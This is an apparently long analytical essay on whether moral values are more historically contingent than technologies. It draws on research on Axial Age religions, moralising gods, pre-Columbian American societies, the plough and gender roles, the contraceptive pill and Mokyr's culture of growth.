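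Baumard and colleagues compared these regions with others, such as Egypt, that they classified as having had no such movement. In their statistical model, wealth predicted where and when the movements began better than population or political complexity did. The new religions were rare where energy capture was below about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day, and much more likely above that level.

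Their explanation comes from life history theory, a branch of biology that studies how organisms divide their effort between the present and the future. People who may starve next year have good reason to take what they can now, while people with enough food and secure housing are better able to be patient and cooperate, so a religion that praises self-control suits them better. If this is right, any society that became rich enough would probably develop an ethical religion, regardless of who its prophets were.

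The weakness of the design is that there were only three beginnings to explain, all within about two centuries. Anything else increasing in those regions at the time, such as coinage, literacy or the use of iron, might predict them about as well. The threshold is also less precise than it sounds, because Morris's figures for the ancient world are rough. It falls in the middle of his range for farming societies, so an error of a few thousand kilocalories could put a region on the other side of it.

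Other objections concern cause and effect. The evolutionary biologist Bernard Crespi suggested in Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?* that religion may have made societies richer by helping people cooperate. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* that most people in a growing farming society did not become richer, because population growth and the elite absorbed the surplus. This matters for a theory about how security changes ordinary people's psychology, though less if the new religions began among the elite. Turchin and colleagues did find that more productive farming went with more moralising religion, especially at middling levels of productivity, so affluence may still be part of the explanation.

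Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Assessment of “Axial Age” Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence*, questioned whether there was a coincidence to explain. They used Seshat, a databank of what historians and archaeologists know about hundreds of past societies, usually recorded at intervals of a century. Scholars have proposed dates for the Axial Age that start as early as 1400 BCE and end as late as 650 CE, depending on whose ideas they include. Mullins and colleagues instead looked for the traits that were supposedly new in the Axial Age, including in regions that Jaspers left out. They found important ones across Afro-Eurasia hundreds and sometimes thousands of years before the period he proposed.

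This result undermines the idea of a single age, but not necessarily convergence. Similar moral ideas that appeared at widely scattered dates look more like separate inventions than the spread of one movement across Eurasia. However, earlier dates also leave more time for ideas to travel, for example from Egypt to Israel.

### Whether punishing gods came before large societies

Moralising gods punish people for wronging one another, not just for neglecting a sacrifice or breaking a taboo. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued in *Big Gods* (2013) that belief in such gods helped societies grow by discouraging strangers from cheating one another.

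Suppose a thief gains 10 from a theft but loses 50 if he is caught. In a village where neighbours catch four thieves in five, the expected penalty is 40, so he is better off not stealing. In a city where they catch one in twenty, the expected penalty is only 2.5, so he gains by stealing. But if he also thinks there is a one in five chance that a god will impose the same penalty, the expected penalty rises to 12.5, and he is again better off not stealing. Real people may not behave like this. Turchin and colleagues note that religious people often describe themselves as more helpful, but that studies of their behaviour have had mixed results.

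*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory using Seshat's records of 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. It combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into a score for social complexity. If moralising gods helped societies grow, complexity should have risen faster after the gods appeared. In the 12 regions with enough data, complexity rose more than five times as fast before the gods appeared as it did afterwards. In ten of the 12, moralising gods appeared within a century of the society reaching roughly a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that such gods did not create large societies but may have helped to hold them together.

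In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found that the databank had no information on whether people believed in moralising gods for 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 per cent. Whitehouse and colleagues had counted all of these as an absence of belief, without saying so in their paper. Only one of the 12 regions, the middle Yellow River valley, had a recorded absence of this belief before it first appeared.

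Most of the gaps were in small societies without writing, so treating them as absences made moralising gods look more recent than they may have been. In Hawai'i, for instance, the first recorded moralising gods coincide with the arrival of Europeans who could write about them, although Polynesian traditions suggest that such beliefs were older. When Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance in each region back by a century, the result reversed, and complexity rose faster after the gods appeared. The original finding is therefore fragile, but the reversal does not establish the opposite, because nobody knows how far back the dates should move.

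Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in July 2021 but maintained its conclusion. They said they should originally have recorded many of the gaps as inferred absences. A corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that the main findings hold with a larger databank.

Turchin and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no measure of moralising religion with a scale based on seven features, such as whether punishment was certain and whether it applied to rulers. A religion with all seven scored 1, and each missing feature halved the score. In 19 regions, complexity rose fastest at a population of about 200,000, and moralising religion increased about 300 years later on average. But neither seemed to cause the other. More intense warfare and more productive farming predicted both.

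Critics led by the anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki objected that many of the inferred absences should still count as missing data. Turchin and colleagues answered that experts had reviewed the codes and that more than 200 pages of written reasons supported them. For the Paris Basin from 3200 to 27 BCE, they reasoned that no known polytheistic religion of pre-Christian Europe made morality its main concern, and that earlier religions probably resembled the known ones. This is better than treating missing data as evidence of absence, but it extends an inference back about 3,000 years by assuming that beliefs changed slowly.

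A study by Joseph Watts and colleagues (2015) avoided some of these gaps by using the family tree of the Austronesian languages, spoken from Madagascar to Easter Island. Related languages show which societies share recent ancestors, so the team could estimate the order in which 96 cultures acquired their beliefs and political systems. Belief in some form of supernatural punishment tended to come before complex politics, but belief in a supreme moralising god did not. Such reconstructions depend heavily on assumptions about the tree, but they suggest that smaller societies could believe in supernatural punishment without a great empire.

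Whether moralising gods or large societies came first has limited bearing on how contingent belief in such gods is. If moralising gods made large societies possible, nearly every large society would have had them. If large societies, war or farming produced the beliefs, they would recur in most alternative histories with large states. If Beheim and colleagues are right that such beliefs were also common in small societies, the beliefs are even less contingent. They would be more contingent if most large states did without moralising gods and only a few adopted them by chance.

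### How many separate beginnings

Far more regions had moralising gods than developed them independently. Whitehouse and colleagues found evidence of such gods before colonial rule in 20 of their 30 regions, across 15 different systems of belief. But Beheim and colleagues point out that in six of the 12 regions Whitehouse and colleagues studied most closely, the first recorded moralising gods arrived with conquerors or missionaries. Whitehouse and colleagues also counted the population of a whole empire as the population of each region it conquered, so three of these regions seemed to grow from a few thousand people to at least 18 million within a century, just before their new gods appeared.

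Native religions, which developed within one society over centuries, are better evidence of whether ethical religions arose independently than religions that missionaries brought. In their reply to critics, Turchin and colleagues sorted 27 native religions by how strongly they linked supernatural punishment to the way people treated one another. Nine had no such belief, 16 had a limited form of it, and only two had a strong form. Morality became the main concern of a native religion in Egypt by the third millennium BCE, and also in Chuuk, a group of small Pacific islands that never had a large state.

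Some supernatural enforcement of morality was therefore common, but native religions centred on morality were rare. This count leaves out religions that began with a founder or a revelation, such as Buddhism, so morality-centred religion had more than two origins. Still, the historian Alan Strathern, commenting on the same research, thinks the most important moralising religions emerged independently in only a few cases.

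Three of Jaspers's five regions, Iran, Israel and Greece, are best treated as one connected group. By about 500 BCE the Persian Empire ruled Judea, many Greek cities and the Indus valley. King Cyrus had allowed exiled Jews to return from Babylon after he captured the city in 539 BCE, and many scholars think Persian religion influenced later Jewish ideas about judgement after death, though the extent is disputed. The Buddha, however, lived in the Ganges valley, well east of Persian territory. China had no known regular contact with India or the Mediterranean until the second century BCE, and Buddhism arrived there around the first century CE, some 500 years after Confucius.

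That leaves about three cases: China, northern India, and the lands from Greece to Iran. If an outcome had an even chance in each, it would appear in all three one time in eight, so three successes out of three are much weaker evidence than five out of five.

Even these three may have had a common cause. Turchin and colleagues found that the spread of cavalry was one of the best predictors of moralising religion. Nomads north of the Black and Caspian Seas learned to fight effectively on horseback around 1000 BCE, and their methods then spread across Eurasia. States facing mounted armies had to become larger and more united, and a shared moral religion may have helped. On this account, Chinese and Indian thinkers could have developed their ideas separately but in response to the same invention, much as Darwin and Wallace both drew on Malthus. Without horses, fewer such religions might have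 arisen, or they might have arisen later.

Cavalry can't have been necessary, though, because Egypt's moralising religion came long before it. Turchin and colleagues also admit that there is little direct evidence that war makes people believe in supernatural punishment, and that some other process linked to war may be the real cause.

The evidence suggests that most histories with large states would include belief in some supernatural punishment for cheating or violence. Religions centred on universal ethics also seem fairly likely to arise, but their timing could vary widely. On the scale devised by Turchin and colleagues, Egypt reached a high level of moralising religion nearly 2,000 years before any other region in the sample. If 2,000 years is a reasonable guess for the possible delay, the Con of such a religion over a 10,000-year horizon would be 0.2.

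Writing is a similarly broad category of technology, and it too began independently in a few places at widely separated dates. When the categories are this broad, values don't look clearly more contingent than technologies. But if moralising religions spread because they helped states fight and hold together, we can infer little from their convergence about values that competition does not favour.

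### Why Christianity and Islam spread

More than half the world's people are now Christian or Muslim. Even if some universal religion was likely to spread, it doesn't follow that it had to be one of these.

In 312 the Roman emperor Constantine defeated a rival outside Rome and credited the Christian God with his victory. He gave money to churches and privileges to clergy, and all but one of the emperors after him were Christians. In 380 Theodosius made Christianity the official religion. Constantine's choice may have mattered less than it seems, because the emperor Galerius had already ended the persecution of Christians in his territories in 311.

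The sociologist Rodney Stark, in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), argued that Constantine was responding to growth that was already under way. Stark assumed 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and growth of 40 per cent per decade. That gives 6.3 million by 300, about a tenth of the empire's population, and 34 million by 350, more than half. At 30 per cent per decade, there would have been only about 900,000 in 300. Stark chose his rate to match historians' estimates for around 300, so his model can't show that growth would have continued at that rate without an emperor's support.

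Persia offers a partial comparison. Its kings supported Zoroastrianism, the religion that grew from Zarathustra's teaching, and Christians there remained a minority. But the kings persecuted Christians partly because they suspected them of loyalty to Christian Rome, so Persia does not show what would have happened if Rome had stayed pagan. Christianity might have remained a large minority religion in both empires. It seems less likely that the Romans would have kept only their old cults, since they could also find a way to live in Judaism, Manichaeism and several philosophical schools.

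The rise of Islam depended on even more particular events. Muhammad began preaching in Mecca around 610 and was wounded in battle in 625, before most of Arabia had accepted his message. From 602 to 628, the Byzantine and Persian empires fought a war that exhausted both. Arab armies then conquered Persia and much of the Byzantine Empire within a few decades. About a century after Muhammad's death in 632, Muslims ruled from Spain to the Indus. If he had died in 625, or if either empire had still been strong in the 630s, Islam might have remained an Arabian religion or disappeared.

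Monotheism in Arabia was much less fragile, and most Arabs would probably have become monotheists of some kind without Muhammad. The rulers of Yemen had adopted monotheism in the late fourth century, Jews and Christians lived in many parts of the peninsula, and at least one rival prophet, Musaylima, attracted a large following in Muhammad's lifetime.

The success of a particular religion is a narrow outcome, like the success of the Latin alphabet, which spread with Roman power and Christian missions. Chance probably had a large influence on both. But which religion succeeds matters more than which alphabet does, because religions differ in how their followers are expected to live. Manichaeism, founded by Mani in third-century Persia, spread as far as North Africa and China, and a Central Asian ruler made it his state religion in the 760s. It later lost its royal protectors and eventually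 died out. Its clergy could not eat meat or kill animals. If Europe had become Manichaean, its most admired people would have been vegetarians, but ordinary Manichaeans could eat meat, so nobody can say how Europeans in general would have treated animals.

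## The Americas and Afro-Eurasia as separate runs of history

The Americas and Afro-Eurasia come much closer to being separate runs of history than China, India and the Mediterranean lands do. Those three may have developed ethical religions separately, but ideas, armies and horses could still travel between them. After rising seas covered the land between Siberia and Alaska about 11,000 years ago, people in the Americas had almost no contact with Africa, Europe and most of Asia until Columbus arrived in 1492. Farming had barely begun anywhere when the separation started, but both hemispheres had cities, kings, priests and tax collectors by the time it ended.

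The first Americans came from north-east Asia long before the land bridge disappeared. Genetic evidence reviewed in *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* suggests that they spread into the continent at least 16,000 years ago. *Characterizing the American Upper Paleolithic* dates their arrival to around 20,000 years ago and proposes that they came by boat along the Pacific coast. *Humans experienced abrupt environmental changes at White Sands during the Last Glacial Maximum* dates human footprints in New Mexico to between 23,500 and 21,700 years ago, though other researchers have challenged the dating. Even the latest of these dates is thousands of years before anyone farmed, so the dispute matters little for the comparison.

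The settlers of the Americas brought fire, stone blades, sewing and probably dogs from Asia. They may also have brought stories and beliefs, since peoples in both Siberia and North America tell of hunters who chased an animal into the sky and became stars. Such similarities may be inherited, so they are weak evidence of convergence. Kingship, taxation and writing are better evidence, because nobody had them when the settlers left Asia.

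There was some later contact. Norse sailors from Greenland built a small settlement in Newfoundland around 1000 CE and soon abandoned it. Polynesians met South Americans by about 1200 and probably got the sweet potato from them. People also kept crossing the Bering Strait. The bow and arrow probably came from Asia that way, and Alaskans traded for small amounts of Asian metal. But there is no good evidence that any of these contacts influenced the cities of Mexico or Peru.

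### Inventions on both sides

The table gives the earliest dates that archaeologists broadly accept, though several could move by centuries. Mesoamerica is the region from central Mexico to northern Central America.

| Invention | Afro-Eurasia | Americas | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pottery | China, 18,000 BCE | Amazon, 5000 BCE | 13,000 |
| Farming | South-west Asia, 9000 BCE | Mexico, 8000 BCE | 1,000 |
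| Copper smelting | South-west Asia and the Balkans, 5000 BCE | Andes, 700 BCE | 4,300 |
| Cities | Mesopotamia, 3500 BCE | Peru, 2600 BCE | 900 |
| Writing | Mesopotamia, 3200 BCE | Mesoamerica, 300 BCE | 2,900 |
| Written calendar | Egypt, 2500 BCE | Mesoamerica, 300 BCE | 2,200 |
| Sign for zero | Babylonia, 300 BCE | Maya cities, 350 CE | 650 |
| Wheeled vehicles | South-west Asia or eastern Europe, 3500 BCE | None | |
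| Iron smelting | South-west Asia, 1500 BCE | None | |

Seven of the nine appeared on both sides, which is good evidence that none of the seven was a fluke. But the Americas were not a single run, because Mesoamerica and the Andes had so little contact that llamas never reached Mexico and writing never reached Peru. The Inca governed perhaps ten million people with the help of quipus, knotted cords that recorded numbers. Writing may therefore be less inevitable than the table suggests, even in a large empire.

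In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly makes the stronger claim that separate continents made their inventions in nearly the same order. He used the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric inventions that arose independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. Twenty-two of them also arose in the Americas. Kelly reports that the order of the inventions correlated at 0.93 across the first three regions and at 0.85 when he added the Americas.

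These correlations are less impressive than they look. The catalogue contains only inventions that recurred, so it cannot show how many did not. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. And people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered natural copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots, which contradicts Kelly's claim that metalwork always followed pottery even though it did not have to.

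### The missing wheel and the missing iron

Mesoamerican craftsmen understood the wheel, since they made small pottery animals that rolled on axles. According to *Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica* (Diehl and Mandeville, 1987), wheels were common in the Americas before Columbus only on these figures. The magazine Cabinet reports that scholars now think the figures were mainly ritual objects, partly because people buried them as offerings when they built mounds. Potters had stopped making them by the time of the Spanish conquest.

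The usual explanation for the lack of carts is that Mesoamericans had no large domestic animals to pull them. Llamas in the Andes could carry light loads but were too small to pull a useful cart, and much of the land was steep. Neither point explains why the Maya did not use handcarts on the straight, raised roads they built across flat country. But people who had wheels were also slow to use them without animals. The wheelbarrow appeared in China roughly 3,500 years after the first wagons, and in Europe about a thousand years after that. The wheel was also evidently not worth using everywhere. In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), the historian Richard Bulliet showed that people in the Middle East largely gave up carts once pack camels became cheaper.

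If the Americas had no carts because they lacked suitable draft animals, the absence of carts was predictable from conditions there, but those conditions may have been an accident. Horses lived in the Americas until about 10,000 years ago, and hunting may have helped to wipe them out. If a few herds had survived and people had tamed them, American transport and warfare might have been very different.

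Another explanation is that the Americas needed more time. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Were the Americas so Underdeveloped when Europeans Reached Them?* (2018), a blog post, compares Mesoamerica in 1000 CE with Mesopotamia in 1500 BCE. From those dates, the Old World had 3,000 years to build on its achievements before Europeans reached the Americas, while the Americas had only 500. This explains the lack of iron smelting better than the lack of wagons. If everything had come 2,900 years later in the Americas, as writing did, people there would have started smelting iron around 1400 CE, so its absence in 1492 would not be very surprising. But they would have had wagons by about 600 BCE. Even if the delay had been 4,300 years, as it was for copper smelting, they would have had wagons by 800 CE.

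Population probably mattered too. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 vary widely, but many are around 50 or 60 million, against about 400 million in the rest of the world. Suppose people in Afro-Eurasia would make a certain invention twice on average over some long period, and the Americas had an eighth as many potential inventors. In the Poisson model of multiple discovery, Afro-Eurasia would have an 86 per cent chance of making the invention at least once, and the Americas would have a 22 per cent chance. A less populous hemisphere would therefore miss many inventions even if its people were just as inventive.

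### Kings, slaves and gods

Institutions in the Americas and Afro-Eurasia match at least as well as inventions do, if we describe both equally broadly. Kings who claimed a special connection with the gods ruled in Egypt, China, the Maya cities and the Inca empire. Most of these states had hereditary nobles who ranked above commoners, and all of them taxed their subjects. Towns under Aztec rule paid in goods such as cloth and cacao, while the Inca demanded labour on fields, roads and military campaigns, much as Egyptian rulers did for their own projects.

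Both hemispheres also had slavery, but the rules varied. Aztecs could become slaves through debt, crime or selling themselves, but their children were free. On the Pacific coast of what is now Canada, foraging peoples took captives in raids and enslaved both them and their children. No lasting movement against all slavery appeared in either hemisphere before 1492. This supports Brown's view that such a movement was unusual, at least among societies without industry or cheap printing.

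Men held most positions of power in both the Americas and Afro-Eurasia, though women occasionally ruled, as Hatshepsut did in Egypt and Lady Six Sky in the Maya city of Naranjo. Aztec women could own property and trade in the markets. Egyptian women could also own property, but women in classical Athens had far fewer such rights. Women's standing seems to have varied about as much within Afro-Eurasia as between the hemispheres.

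Human sacrifice has a long history in both the Americas and Afro-Eurasia, although the difference looks sharper here because the Aztecs were still killing captives in public in 1519 and the Inca sacrificed children on mountain tops. China's Shang kings sacrificed thousands of people in the late second millennium BCE, and early Egyptian kings had servants killed and buried near them. Chinese emperors finally stopped having concubines killed at their funerals in 1464.

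Elapsed time may also explain why American states still practiced human sacrifice when the Spanish arrived. Writing was then about 1,800 years old in Mesoamerica, an age it had reached in the Old World around 1400 BCE, not long before the Shang sacrifices. American states might have given up the practice if they had remained isolated for longer. Carballo (2022), in *Governance Strategies in Precolonial Central Mexico*, compares popular accounts of the Aztecs, which focus heavily on sacrifice, to a history of Rome devoted mainly to crucifixions and gladiators.

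Morality had a limited place in Aztec religion. People's fate after death depended mostly on how they had died. Warriors killed in battle and women who died in childbirth joined the sun, while most others went to an underworld regardless of their conduct. Yet the god Tezcatlipoca saw and punished wrongdoing, and people could confess sexual offences to a priest of the goddess Tlazolteotl. Inca subjects also confessed, because they thought theft, murder or disloyalty to the ruler could bring illness. Supernatural punishment in both religions resembled the limited form that was common elsewhere. However, most of the written evidence comes from Spanish priests or people they had taught, so it may make both religions look more Christian than they were.

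Some values and institutions appeared on only one side. As far as anyone knows, no American religion set out to convert all peoples, as Buddhism, Christianity and Islam did. No American state issued coins either, although Mesoamericans used cacao beans as money. These are narrower outcomes than religion or money in general, so it is less surprising that they did not recur.

### Shared power at Tlaxcala and Teotihuacan

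Some Mesoamerican states shared power instead of concentrating it in one king. Even the Aztec Empire began as an alliance of three city-states, and Cholula had two paramount rulers. The best-documented example is Tlaxcala, which resisted the Aztecs for about a century before the Spanish arrived. According to Carballo, a council of perhaps a few hundred people, open to commoners, governed it, and archaeologists have found no houses there grand enough to call palaces. Hernán Cortés, who led the Spanish conquest, compared its government to those of Venice, Genoa and Pisa.

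Spanish commanders usually looked for a single ruler to negotiate with, so Cortés had no obvious reason to invent a council. But the Tlaxcalans became Spain's main allies, and many later accounts come from people who wanted privileges for them. Carballo thinks the four allied cities in those accounts were probably districts of one city that its people reorganised on paper after the conquest.

Fargher, Blanton and Heredia Espinoza (2022), in *Collective Action, Good Government, and Democracy in Tlaxcallan, Mexico*, argue that an Athenian of the fifth century BCE would have recognised Tlaxcala's government as similar to his own. They look for the values behind Athenian democracy, especially equal rights among citizens and freedom of speech, rather than for copies of its juries and councils. They have only circumstantial evidence that Tlaxcala had a general assembly in which all male citizens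 could vote. They therefore make a stronger case that power was widely shared than that Tlaxcala was a democracy in the Athenian sense.

Teotihuacan, a city of more than 100,000 people near modern Mexico City, is harder to interpret because its people left no long texts. Many of them lived in comfortable apartment compounds, and archaeologists have found no certain royal tomb. The same article gives the city a Gini index of 0.12, against about 0.38 for classical Athens, on a scale from 0 (everyone has equal wealth) to 1 (one person has everything). The Teotihuacan figure is based on home sizes, so it could miss other kinds of wealth. Around 200 CE, someone had the power to sacrifice well over a hundred people during the building of a single pyramid. Some archaeologists therefore think the city had strong kings at first and shared power only later, while others think it had kings throughout.

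Independent Media Institute's *Archaeology Is Flipping the Script on What We Know About Ancient Mesoamerica* (2023) claims that cooperative government was at least as common as despotism in ancient Mesoamerica. Ruins without texts are not enough to establish how common it was, but Tlaxcala is good evidence that shared government was not an accident unique to Greece. Both hemispheres had kingdoms and some states without kings. Which kind of state was strongest when industrialisation began may have been more contingent.

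### One scale of complexity

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) tested whether societies on different continents developed similarly. They used the same 414 societies and 51 measures from the Seshat databank as Whitehouse and colleagues' study of moralising gods, and grouped the measures into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, record-keeping, kinds of text, and money. Societies that scored highly on one characteristic tended to score highly on the others, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.88.

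They then used principal component analysis, a method that looks for a single combined score to account for as much of the variation between cases as possible. One score accounted for 77.2 per cent of the variation in the nine characteristics. So if we know a society had a large population and several levels of officials, we can make a good guess about its roads and records.

In the test most relevant to the Americas, Turchin and colleagues used societies outside North America to work out how nine characteristics were related, then used those relationships to estimate each characteristic of the North American societies from the other eight. They did the same for South America. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.74 for South America. But the test covered only 11 North American and five South American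 societies, and one South American characteristic scored −24.57, far worse than guessing the average.

The statistician Andrew Gelman found the data interesting but thought the conclusions were too grand, and in *Can’t keep up with the flood of gobbledygook* (2017) he called the paper an "innocent little data analysis" presented with some bravado. A reader of his blog pointed out that about 20 per cent of the data were missing and that Turchin and colleagues had estimated the missing values from the rest, which could make the characteristics look more closely related than they were. Turchin and colleagues report that their results hold under many different assumptions about missing data.

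In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same data and noted that researchers would already expect the nine characteristics to rise together. They also found a pattern that the single score hides. Old World societies typically grew in size, then improved their writing, records and money, and then grew again. Most of the American societies in the sample never reached the second stage. The Inca state grew very large but had much weaker information systems than Old World states of similar complexity.

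Shin and colleagues suggest that American societies stayed small because they lacked animals to carry people and heavy loads, and so had less need for writing. The Maya are a problem for this explanation because they developed full writing in small city-states without pack animals. The sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, so it probably understates American record-keeping.

For the asymmetry claim, the study's main limitation is that its nine characteristics measure how societies were organised, not what their people valued. None of them covers slavery, sacrifice or the treatment of women. The score also captures little about who held power, so a society governed by a council, as Tlaxcala was, could score the same as one ruled by a despot. The study is evidence that large states tend to need officials and records, but it provides little evidence on whether they tend to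 share a moral outlook.

### How little two runs prove

Suppose we have no idea how likely a trait is to appear in a run of history, and treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. This is a uniform prior. If the trait then appears in s out of n independent runs, the estimated chance that it will appear in the next one is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With two runs, the estimates and their ranges of uncertainty are:

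| Found in | Chance in a third run | Range with a 90% chance of containing the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs | 3/4 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| One run | 1/2 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| Neither run | 1/4 | 0.02 to 0.63 |

These ranges overlap so much that two runs give us little basis for ranking traits by how likely they are to appear. Writing appeared in both hemispheres and wheeled vehicles in only one, yet on these assumptions there is still a one in five chance that wheeled vehicles are more likely to appear than writing.

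Even these estimates may be too high. Most people who draw up such lists start with things that mattered in Afro-Eurasia and then check whether the Americas had them too. In that case, only the run in the Americas counts as a test, and the estimate falls to 2/3 for a trait that the Americas shared and 1/3 for one that they lacked.

This comparison does not favour the claim that moral change is more contingent than technological change, though a different list could easily reverse the result. Kingship, taxation, social rank, slavery, human sacrifice, male rule and some supernatural punishment all appeared in both the Americas and Afro-Eurasia, while two of the nine inventions did not. A defender of the claim can reply that competition favoured these institutions because they helped early farming states control people and fight, and that the contingent values are those that competition does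 not select for or against.

The comparison ended too early to test the values that longtermists care about most. After 1492, European diseases and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas, and European powers replaced their states. Abolition, votes for women and same-sex marriage spread during or after the Industrial Revolution, which began in only one hemisphere. If the Americas had stayed isolated and industrialised 2,900 years after Britain, matching their delay in developing writing, we could not compare the values of the two industrial societies until about 4700 CE.

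## How technology and values shape each other

In much of Afro-Eurasia, large draft animals pulled ploughs as well as carts, and the plough may have changed what people there thought women should do. The claim that values are more historically contingent than technologies treats the two as if they varied independently. If a technology can produce a norm, or a norm can produce a technology, the contingency of one affects the contingency of the other.

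### Ploughs and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that ideas about women's place came partly from how people farmed. Pulling a plough or controlling the animal that pulls it takes a lot of upper-body strength, which gives men an advantage. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did, and is hard to combine with looking after small children. Women therefore did less of the farming where people used ploughs than where they used hoes. In plough societies, men worked in the fields and women worked at home, and this division came to seem natural.

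Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether plough farming shaped gender roles, using a database of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups. They scored each group's division of farm work from 1 (only men farmed) to 5 (only women did). The average was about 3, and groups with ploughs scored 0.88 points lower than groups without them, after adjustments for climate, livestock and political organisation. They then matched the groups to 7,612 modern languages to estimate what share of each country's people had plough-using ancestors. Women's participation in the labour force was about 15 percentage points lower in a country where everyone had such ancestors than in one where nobody did, after similar adjustments.

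Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this possibility, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops the land suited. Attitudes to women could not have determined that. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, but the two groups have similar yields and uses. Land suited to the first group predicted both ploughing in the past and less equal gender norms today. The researchers also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Those whose ancestors had used the plough held less egalitarian views about gender than others born in the same country, which suggests that families pass the norm on.

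Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that many studies of this kind may mistake similarities between neighbours for effects of the distant past. Most of Europe ploughed and most of sub-Saharan Africa did not, so a hundred countries may amount to only a few independent cases. But Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that the plough result still held after correcting for this problem. FORRT's *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, a record of attempts to reproduce the study, lists a reanalysis by Baiardi and Naghi that found an even larger effect on women's employment.

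If the result is right, this norm is less contingent than it looks. In most reruns of history, farmers with oxen and good wheat land would probably start ploughing, and similar ideas about women's work would follow. But the study covers only views about work outside the home. Men also ruled the Aztec and Inca states, where nobody had ox-drawn ploughs. Later changes can outweigh the plough's influence. Europeans and their descendants overseas have a long history of ploughing, but their countries are now above average for gender equality at work.

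### The pill and the laws that restricted it

The contraceptive pill is a more recent and better documented case of technology and law interacting. The United States approved the pill in 1960. By 1965, 41 per cent of married women under 30 who used any contraception were taking it. But single women under the age of majority, usually 21, needed a parent's consent until states began to change their laws in the late 1960s.

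Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, used the different dates of these changes as a natural experiment. They compared college graduates born in different years and states, controlling for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes. Legal access to the pill at 18 reduced the share who married before 23 by about two percentage points, and access by 17 reduced it by about three. These reductions equal 24 to 37 per cent of the fall in that share between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s. Goldin and Katz suggest that the pill also helped women who never took it, because later marriage overall left more potential partners for those who waited.

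They also estimated that the pill accounted for 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of a 1.7-point rise in the share of women graduates working as lawyers, doctors, dentists or vets. This estimate is less secure because it compares women born in different years across the whole country, and feminism and laws against discrimination were spreading at the same time. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, disputes the marriage result too. She finds that the pill probably contributed to the sexual revolution, but that access to abortion, rather than the pill, allowed many women to delay marriage and motherhood. If she is right, much of the change came from legalising a procedure that doctors already knew how to perform.

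The pill may have changed values more directly through its effects on sexual behavior. Hopster cites chastity as a value that has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries since the 1960s.

Values also influenced the pill's development. Carl Djerassi at the drug company Syntex made a suitable hormone in 1951, and Frank Colton at its rival Searle independently made a closely related one in 1952. Turning these hormones into a contraceptive depended more on particular people. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger persuaded the heiress Katharine McCormick to pay for the research, and in 1953 McCormick promised to fund it until it was finished. Without them, a contraceptive pill would probably still have come, but perhaps years later.

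The pill made little difference to young single women until the law changed, and the legal change would not have given them access to the pill if nobody had developed it. If they needed both, removing either would have left them without access, so each has a contingency (Con) of 1. Their access therefore cannot be divided into a technological share and a moral share that add up to the whole.

### Whether sustained invention needed a particular culture

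The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that values have a much larger effect on technology. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he asks why invention in Europe kept going after 1700, when earlier bursts of invention, including China's under the Song dynasty, had faded. Craftsmen can improve a tool by trial and error, but they tend to run out of improvements if nobody knows why the tool works. Mokyr thinks Europeans escaped this limit because an educated minority came to believe that people could understand nature and should use that understanding to make life better.

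Francis Bacon wrote the most influential statement of this belief in the early seventeenth century. It spread through the Republic of Letters, a network of scholars who wrote to one another across Europe, published their results and won reputations by persuading their peers. Europe's political divisions protected these scholars, because a thinker persecuted by one ruler could move to another's territory. Despite these divisions, shared languages and printed books gave new ideas an audience across the continent. Mokyr does not think this combination was bound to arise.

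The economic historian Robert Allen puts more weight on prices, arguing in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British inventors made machines that saved labour and burned coal because British labour was expensive and coal was cheap. He calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for making several threads at once, would have been a good investment in England but a poor one in France and a loss in India. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider later found that English hand-spinners earned much less than Allen had assumed, which weakens this example. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as those of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain pulled ahead because it had coal within easy reach and land in the Americas.

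These critics better explain why industry grew in Britain than why invention continued. Coal gave mine owners a reason to want the first practical steam engine, which Thomas Newcomen built in 1712. But atmospheric pressure drove the engine's piston, and natural philosophers had not shown that air has weight until the previous century. The flying shuttle, however, needed no science, so the culture Mokyr describes can't have been necessary for every invention of the period.

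If Mokyr is right about sustained invention, the contingency of the values behind industrial technology carries over to the technology itself. An outcome that requires a certain value can't be more likely than that value. Suppose half of all reruns of history develop a culture of inquiry, and 90 per cent of those industrialise. If industrialising requires such a culture, only 45 per cent of all reruns industrialise. If a fifth of the other reruns industrialise by some other route, the total rises to only 55 per cent.

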